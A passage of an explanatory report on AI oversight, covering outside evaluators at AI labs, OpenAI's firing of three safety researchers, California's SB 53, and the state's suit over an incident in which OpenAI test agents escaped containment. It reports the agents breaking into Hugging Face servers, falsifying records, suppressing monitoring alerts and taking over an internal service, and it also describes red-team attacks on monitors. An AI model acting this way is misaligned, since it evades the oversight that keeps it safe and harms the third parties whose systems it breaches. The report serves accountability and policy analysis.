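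Both sides still had to trust parts of the system that Google controlled. The method also protects only the test, so it doesn't help an evaluator find out why managers let a dangerous run continue. For that, the evaluator needs to read the managers' messages and talk to them.

### What evaluators don't know how to measure

An evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish may still lack reliable methods. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research admitted to a lack of "good approaches" for understanding what AI agents are doing when many work together. He had seen the agents' written reasoning, which few outsiders see.

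In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main worry about the model was that it could recognise when it was being tested. Declining to give a verdict is more honest than publishing a weak one. But if companies cite the number of outside evaluators as proof of safety, they should also say how many of them reached a conclusion.

Evaluators can answer narrower technical questions more easily. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. It is clear whether an attack got past the monitor, so the evaluator can show the company exactly what to fix. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would act against its developers if given the chance.

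### How much assurance the agreements offer

None of the agreements is a full audit of a company yet, but the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed give a rough idea of how far each agreement might get.

METR's placement inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, which takes months and relies on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. METR can see internal systems, talk to staff and publish without approval. It would also need to examine decision records and past incidents across the company to reach AAL-2. AAL-3 would require the authority to examine any decision and monitor continuously, which METR doesn't have.

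Apollo has enough time for AAL-2 and could see some of the evidence that level requires, but OpenAI chooses whom Apollo talks to and can withhold documents. A fairer description is AAL-1 with unusually deep technical access. METR's work at OpenAI has similar depth on a single training run but provides little evidence about the rest of the company. Transluce's six weeks would be long enough for an AAL-1 audit, but its work covers only one set of tests.

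SecureBio's review of one chapter falls short of AAL-1 because that level includes tests of the system itself. Faculty's terms are too unsettled to rate. The scale doesn't apply to Goodfire's work, because nobody has asked Goodfire to judge OpenAI's safety claims.

Tom's Hardware reports that some critics reject private auditors altogether. They point to the conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies hire their own auditors, and want governments to do the auditing instead. Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, in which examiners work inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them.

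METR's review of automated research, published on 5 November, is the most substantial outside finding since Anthropic let evaluators in. It came only three weeks after the announcement, and METR's list of publications does not attribute it to the embedded team. Still, it gives some idea of what deep access can produce, because METR used private figures to find that Anthropic was very close to its own threshold.

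OpenAI's assessors will take longer. If they started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. OpenAI may release several new models before then, and the announced terms don't require it to wait for either report.

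## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company learn little unless its staff are willing to talk to them. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Six weeks later, it announced its agreements with outside evaluators. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders and for speaking up about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

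### The leak investigation

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning. It argued that companies should preserve this way of seeing how an AI agent makes decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

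In summer 2026 some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

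Greenblatt was also one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Korbak told colleagues he was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt messaged each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

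Greenblatt's two roles make the dispute hard to judge. Messaging him about the agents' logs could be part of Korbak's job, but messaging him about the design of an unreleased model could be a serious breach.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI nevertheless began looking for the source, and its security staff called in several employees. They asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story,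 so the meetings may have happened slightly earlier.

### The two accounts

The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each posted an explanation on X. OpenAI replied the next day with a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full.

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext for punishing safety advocacy and work with outsiders | "Clear policies on handling sensitive information", broken more than once |
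| The Astra story | They were not the source, and never gave confidential information to anyone outside | Its statement does not accuse them of being the source |
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI told Korbak this was the reason, though talking to METR was his job; it told Balesni he spoke too much to safety organisations | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason |
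| An executive's email | OpenAI gave this as Wang's reason; she had asked to lose her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Written reasons | They received none | It generally keeps employment matters private |

Both sides agree that some of the three used Signal and that Wang could read an executive's email. Nearly everything else in the table is an unsupported claim. OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or what harm it did. Neither side has released the Signal messages, and some may no longer exist.

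OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. Wang says the company told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but its spokeswoman later said the access wasn't the problem. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with an email, but it could have said so without revealing the email's contents. OpenAI also promised in its statement to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", and the mistake Wang describes sounds like a good-faith one.

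The company has been just as unclear about METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. But in an NPR report published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was at least part of the reason for the dismissals, as Korbak says OpenAI told him.

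There are also good arguments for OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help an attacker as well as a competitor. Disappearing messages protect the owner of a stolen phone, but they also prevent an employer from finding out what an employee shared. And a company that publishes detailed accusations against former staff may get sued. thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI here, accepts that it could have good reasons it can't easily disclose.

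OpenAI also called in other employees, but only these three are known to have lost their jobs. The company evidently treated people differently, which could be because of what they had done, how much trouble they had caused, or both. A manager may punish a real breach more harshly when a critic commits it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats other staff who message outsiders on Signal, but OpenAI has not published that either.

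### Whether staff will still talk

In their letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did not drop METR, but its November agreement with the group was narrower than Altman had promised. The narrower terms may be unrelated to the dismissals, because OpenAI was already bargaining for tight control over what evaluators could publish.

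Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has a grievance. thezvi noticed that current staff had said nothing publicly about the dismissals, which fits Korbak's account but could also be ordinary caution about a personnel matter. Such fear would especially weaken an assessment like Apollo Research's, which relies partly on interviews with employees whom OpenAI selects.

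The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This seems the most useful request in the letter, and it would help OpenAI too, because nobody could claim they didn't know the rule. Anthropic already has such a rule for METR's embedded team. An Anthropic researcher who gave METR details of a new model architecture would also be breaking the rules, but would know that beforehand.

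A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI had already publicly committed to the first two, so its agreement added little.

### Earlier disputes over what staff may say

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. His case resembles the later one, except that OpenAI apparently told him exactly what it accused him of.

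Jan Leike, who jointly led the same team, resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching a "breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). His statement is good evidence of how the head of a safety team saw the company, but not of whether any particular model was unsafe.

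Few former employees spoke as openly. One reason became public that month, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had given up equity to stay free to speak. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, though such a threat can deter criticism without being carried out. The company released former staff from the promise.

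In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to drop their bans on criticism, tolerate open disagreement, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public if those steps failed. In July, a group of US senators told Altman in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, that the public needed to be able to trust OpenAI's "employment practices" as well as its safety.

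OpenAI has since addressed the most obvious of these complaints, the ban on criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say it. Balesni wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. The 2026 dispute was about communication with the independent organisation. A researcher can be free to post opinions on social media and still not know how much to tell an evaluator.

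### Whom staff can tell inside OpenAI

An OpenAI employee with a safety concern can go to a manager or to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on launches. The company set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and later that year published a whistleblowing policy that forbids retaliation for protected reports.

OpenAI's most powerful internal check is its Safety and Security Committee. The board created it in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), so it couldn't independently oversee his decisions. Later that year, OpenAI made it an "independent Board oversight committee" without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*). By February 2025, OpenAI described the committee's job as overseeing major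 model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company that builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing the change. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission to benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits.

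The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that other launches were delayed because it wanted more information. He said management had not resisted. His testimony was under oath, so it is better evidence than a press statement, but outsiders don't know which models he meant or what was wrong with them.

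Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly all of them were overseeing themselves. Two newer directors run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

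The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who is well qualified to challenge the company, to its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing models. He will observe the company's board but have no vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment appears to satisfy another of the conditions, which requires a second director who sits only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. Christiano kept his government post and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

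It isn't clear whether the committee can act on a dismissal. Firing a researcher who monitors dangerous models could well count as a safety matter, but OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three addressed their letter to board members, the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of the management the committee is supposed to oversee.

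The researchers wrote in the letter that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The directors concerned would know whether this is true, which is another reason to want a reply from the board.

Internal channels can also fail without anyone losing a job. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats about one such case. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and complained that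 OpenAI had left it out of an earlier reply to Congress. If the account is accurate, the two did what employees are supposed to do under a whistleblowing policy, and the executives still put the schedule first.

### What internal auditors could add

Banks and other large companies usually have a permanent internal audit team that checks whether managers follow the company's own rules. Its members are employees, but its head reports to the board, and management can't dismiss that person on its own. At OpenAI, such a team could work for the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee would no longer have to rely on what executives choose to tell it.

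Internal auditors could have followed up on the two employees' warning, or on the 27 June alert that failed to stop the test. They could also review the dismissals by reading the investigation file and comparing the three cases with how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rules. OpenAI's main objection to outsiders, that they might leak its secrets, applies much less to its own employees. Internal auditors would also stay for years, whereas Apollo has four months.

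However, internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers. They normally report in private, so the public would learn nothing from them unless the board published their findings. They would help most if outside evaluators could read their reports and ask why management had rejected a recommendation.

### Whom SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably cover Korbak and Balesni, who both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Whether it would cover Wang is less certain, because she was a programme manager on the safety team.

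A protected employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. The employee can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

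Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote soon after the dismissals that existing law protects Californians who report to the government or internally, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an AI safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted fairly because he didn't know what the three researchers had shared.

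There is good reason to limit the list of protected recipients, because if staff could send secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation, companies would have little protection against spies or careless recipients. That reason is weaker for an evaluator that the company has chosen, vetted and bound to secrecy, and the law could add such evaluators to the list without opening it to everyone. At present, an employee who tells METR about an ignored alert has only the protection that the company's own rules provide.

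SB 53 probably doesn't help the three researchers if OpenAI fired them for what they told Greenblatt, but it might if OpenAI fired them for warning executives and a board member about models that nobody could monitor. They would still have to show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger, and OpenAI could reply that they were taking part in a general debate about future designs.

OpenAI could be liable under SB 53 even if retaliation was only one of its reasons for the dismissals. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would have to meet that standard with the evidence it has so far kept private.

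### Inquiries since October

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by mid-November. California sued the company on 16 November under consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, so a ruling would not decide whether the dismissals were legal. The FTC investigation that Nolan mentions concerns AI companies' safety practices in general.

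On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not compel an answer.

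## California's frontier AI law and its suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take OpenAI to court, whereas the House Democrats could only ask it for answers. Since January 2026 he has been able to use SB 53, a law for frontier AI companies that requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and penalises them for breaking those rules. But when Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, he relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

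### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from AI, and then convened a working group to propose a framework for regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, also introduced SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025.

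The law, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers.

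SB 53 defines frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power, which leaves less room for argument than the word "frontier" alone. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it had better models, but a model's rank doesn't matter under SB 53. However, outsiders usually can't check how much computing power a company used. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update these definitions, and it must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

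### What companies must publish and report

| Duty | Who | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
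| Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators | Large developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
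| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A system card can satisfy both duties at deployment. Unlike the White House and Seoul promises, SB 53 sets a deadline, which would have caused trouble for Google in March 2025. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. Google could have claimed that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a kind of evaluation, but that would have been hard to argue when hundreds of millions of people could use the model for free.

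The law is weaker on what the reports must contain. A company has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments, so it could comply with a report as uninformative as those that Reed and colleagues criticised. It can also redact material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which preserves the evidence in case the attorney general asks for it later.

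The public learns much less about internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on it to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers won't learn which company had which incident.

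SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so if he chooses not to, a campaign group or an injured customer can't sue for it instead.

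### Disclosure without an audit

SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could report that none were involved and still comply. The Seoul pledge is similar, but under SB 53 the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that gives no answer.

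An earlier draft would also have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the requirement would not start until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The worry about a shortage of auditors was reasonable, but 2030 looks late given Brundage and colleagues' estimate that auditors could already do AAL-1 work in January 2026. The legislature dropped the audit requirement from the final text.

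Without auditors, the attorney general can learn whether a company followed its framework only from published documents, the press or an employee who comes forward.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that this rating called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, as well as against misuse by criminals.

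OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read its framework as requiring those extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

OpenAI broke no promise if its reading is right, but if The Midas Project's is right, it could owe a penalty even though the launch did no known harm, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 has a good-faith defence for false statements but none for a company that misreads its own rules. A court could still treat an honest mistake as less severe.

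No official decision on the complaint appears to be public. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to answer such a complaint or to explain why he hasn't acted on it. A court could decide what OpenAI's framework means, but only if he sues.

The dispute also exposes an incentive to write vague rules. SB 53 turns a company's voluntary rules into legal duties, so precise rules carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company can also weaken a rule if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. That wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but it would make the same conduct legal next time. The requirement to explain the change still has some value, since critics can quote the explanation against the company.

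### Why the July attack fell outside SB 53

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test for SB 53, and the law largely failed it. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. SB 53 defines such a risk by its scale, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
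3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack, and nothing suggests that it did close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves the fourth category, which arguably applies because some of the agents made false entries to mislead whoever read their records, and OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would have to show that this behaviour materially raised the risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

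*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This seems the more natural reading of the law, though no court has tested it. On that reading, agents could break into dozens of servers at another company without anyone having to tell the state.

Other parts of SB 53 would have applied only weakly. The law requires no public report for a model that a company never deploys, so OpenAI didn't owe one for the research model behind most of the attack. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI also had to send the state summaries of any assessments it made of that risk, but only every three months, which is too slow for officials who need to know within days that agents have taken over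 an internal service.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

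The change would close the most obvious gap, because the agents copied private code from Hugging Face. But it would not cover incidents that stay inside the developer's network. When agents took control of an OpenAI service in early July, no third party's information was at risk, yet that event should have alerted someone before the attack. A better rule would also cover an agent that defeats its developer's containment, even if nobody outside has been harmed yet.

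### What the state alleges

Without waiting for an amendment, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

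The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover page, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The state has not made a violation of SB 53 a separate claim, but SB 53 could still come up under the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

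The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and allowed agents into other people's systems without permission. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

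OpenAI's technical report describes the mishandled alert of 27 June, which is good evidence for the second half of that allegation. The first half depends on exactly what OpenAI had promised and when. A claim that it monitors every test would be much easier to prove false than a general claim that it monitors its models.

The state can win on this claim without showing that the attack came close to a catastrophe, which is probably the main advantage of the older law. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, and a false claim about the security of an ordinary test might not fall into either category.

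For the second claim, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that unsafe training and testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. OpenAI can reply that its agents are known to have broken into only a limited number of systems, and that hacking tests show a company which models are dangerous. But the state objects only to unsafe tests, and OpenAI could have run the same tests in a better sandbox.

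Bonta has prepared for the possibility that OpenAI might also argue that it has fixed the problem, so there is no nuisance left to stop. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

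Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in the weeks before it support that claim, at least about the risk that agents would escape again. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted an attack by hundreds of agents on a particular company, but a court may not require foresight that specific.

OpenAI itself connected the attack to its loss of control. The complaint simplifies this by suggesting that the company discovered the loss only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The correction doesn't help OpenAI much, because its staff already knew about the takeover of an internal service in early July.

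The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for facts it believes but has not yet proved. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK.

### More than 80 losses of control

The state says in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

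OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They may not all resemble the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent getting around a network restriction and asking a public chatbot a question might count as one loss of control, as might 700 agents attacking another company. The figure doesn't show how much harm the agents did, but it is worrying even if most of the cases were minor, because each was a failure of containment.

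A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. OpenAI had been reviewing its past tests since July, so it may have found some of the 80 incidents because of better detection. Without a similar count from Anthropic, Google or Meta, outsiders can't tell whether 80 is high.

The state blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. It accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and says it answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office saying the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

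OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and would continue to. When the subpoena arrived, he had said that OpenAI would provide information about the July attack and its response. Both sides could be describing the same documents if OpenAI sent many about Hugging Face and few about anything else. A judge can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over, so this may be one of the easier disputes to settle.

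### How much OpenAI could have to pay

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
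| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety claim (assuming a million) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The first three totals are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The last would be a serious expense, but the state would first have to prove that OpenAI made a misleading claim and then persuade the court to count each person who received it as a separate violation. The figure of a million customers is only an illustration. For 80 violations, SB 53 would have allowed a maximum penalty of $80 million, 400 times as much for a single defendant, but most of the 80 cases probably didn't violate SB 53.

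The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement, and to restore any money or property it acquired through unfair competition. This could cost far more than $200,000, but the amount would be hard to calculate. OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack, so the state might have to argue that careless testing helped the company sell other models sooner. OpenAI would reply that it could have earned the same money with careful testing.

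The injunction Bonta wants is probably the most important part of the suit, because OpenAI could face further penalties if it disobeyed a court order to change how it works. For instance, a judge could make OpenAI's voluntary 30-minute rule for serious alerts mandatory, have someone outside the company check that staff follow it, and require an inspection before a dangerous test restarts. This would make OpenAI, though not other companies, accountable for those promises.

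A court order would bind OpenAI but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. A judge who isn't a computer scientist would have to write rules for systems that change every few months, and a badly written rule could block the tests that reveal a model's dangers. The case could also take years, or end in a settlement that leaves the legal questions open.

### Whether the state has singled OpenAI out

Pusateri complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or the company's goals.

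He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, and California has not sued Anthropic or Meta over their breaches. But the state's case rests largely on what OpenAI told the public and how it handled its warnings, and other companies' breaches don't rebut that. The attack on Hugging Face was also the largest known incident of its kind, which made it a sensible place for a prosecutor with limited staff to start. Bonta's office said in September that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, so other suits may follow.

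Pusateri's point is stronger as an argument about incentives, because much of what the state knows about the July attack comes from reports that OpenAI published or helped outsiders write. The state could avoid discouraging such reports by asking for lighter penalties when a company discloses an incident promptly and in full.

Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also has a financial reason to go easy on the company. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

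### What it means to rely on older law

OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that SB 53 replaced the older laws for frontier AI. SB 53 explicitly leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company could comply with it fully and still lose an unfair competition case.

The older laws also have a weakness in that the attorney general usually uses them after something has gone wrong. OpenAI did not have to show the state its sandboxes before the July tests, and a state victory in this case would not by itself require other companies to do so. A claim about misleading statements also works best against a company that has made many promises. If a competitor had said nothing about its sandboxes, the state would have to rely on its other arguments.

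SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, which commits them to some promises, though the promises can be vague. If a developer misdescribes what it does, the attorney general can use either SB 53, which has a higher penalty for each violation, or the Unfair Competition Law, which applies more broadly.

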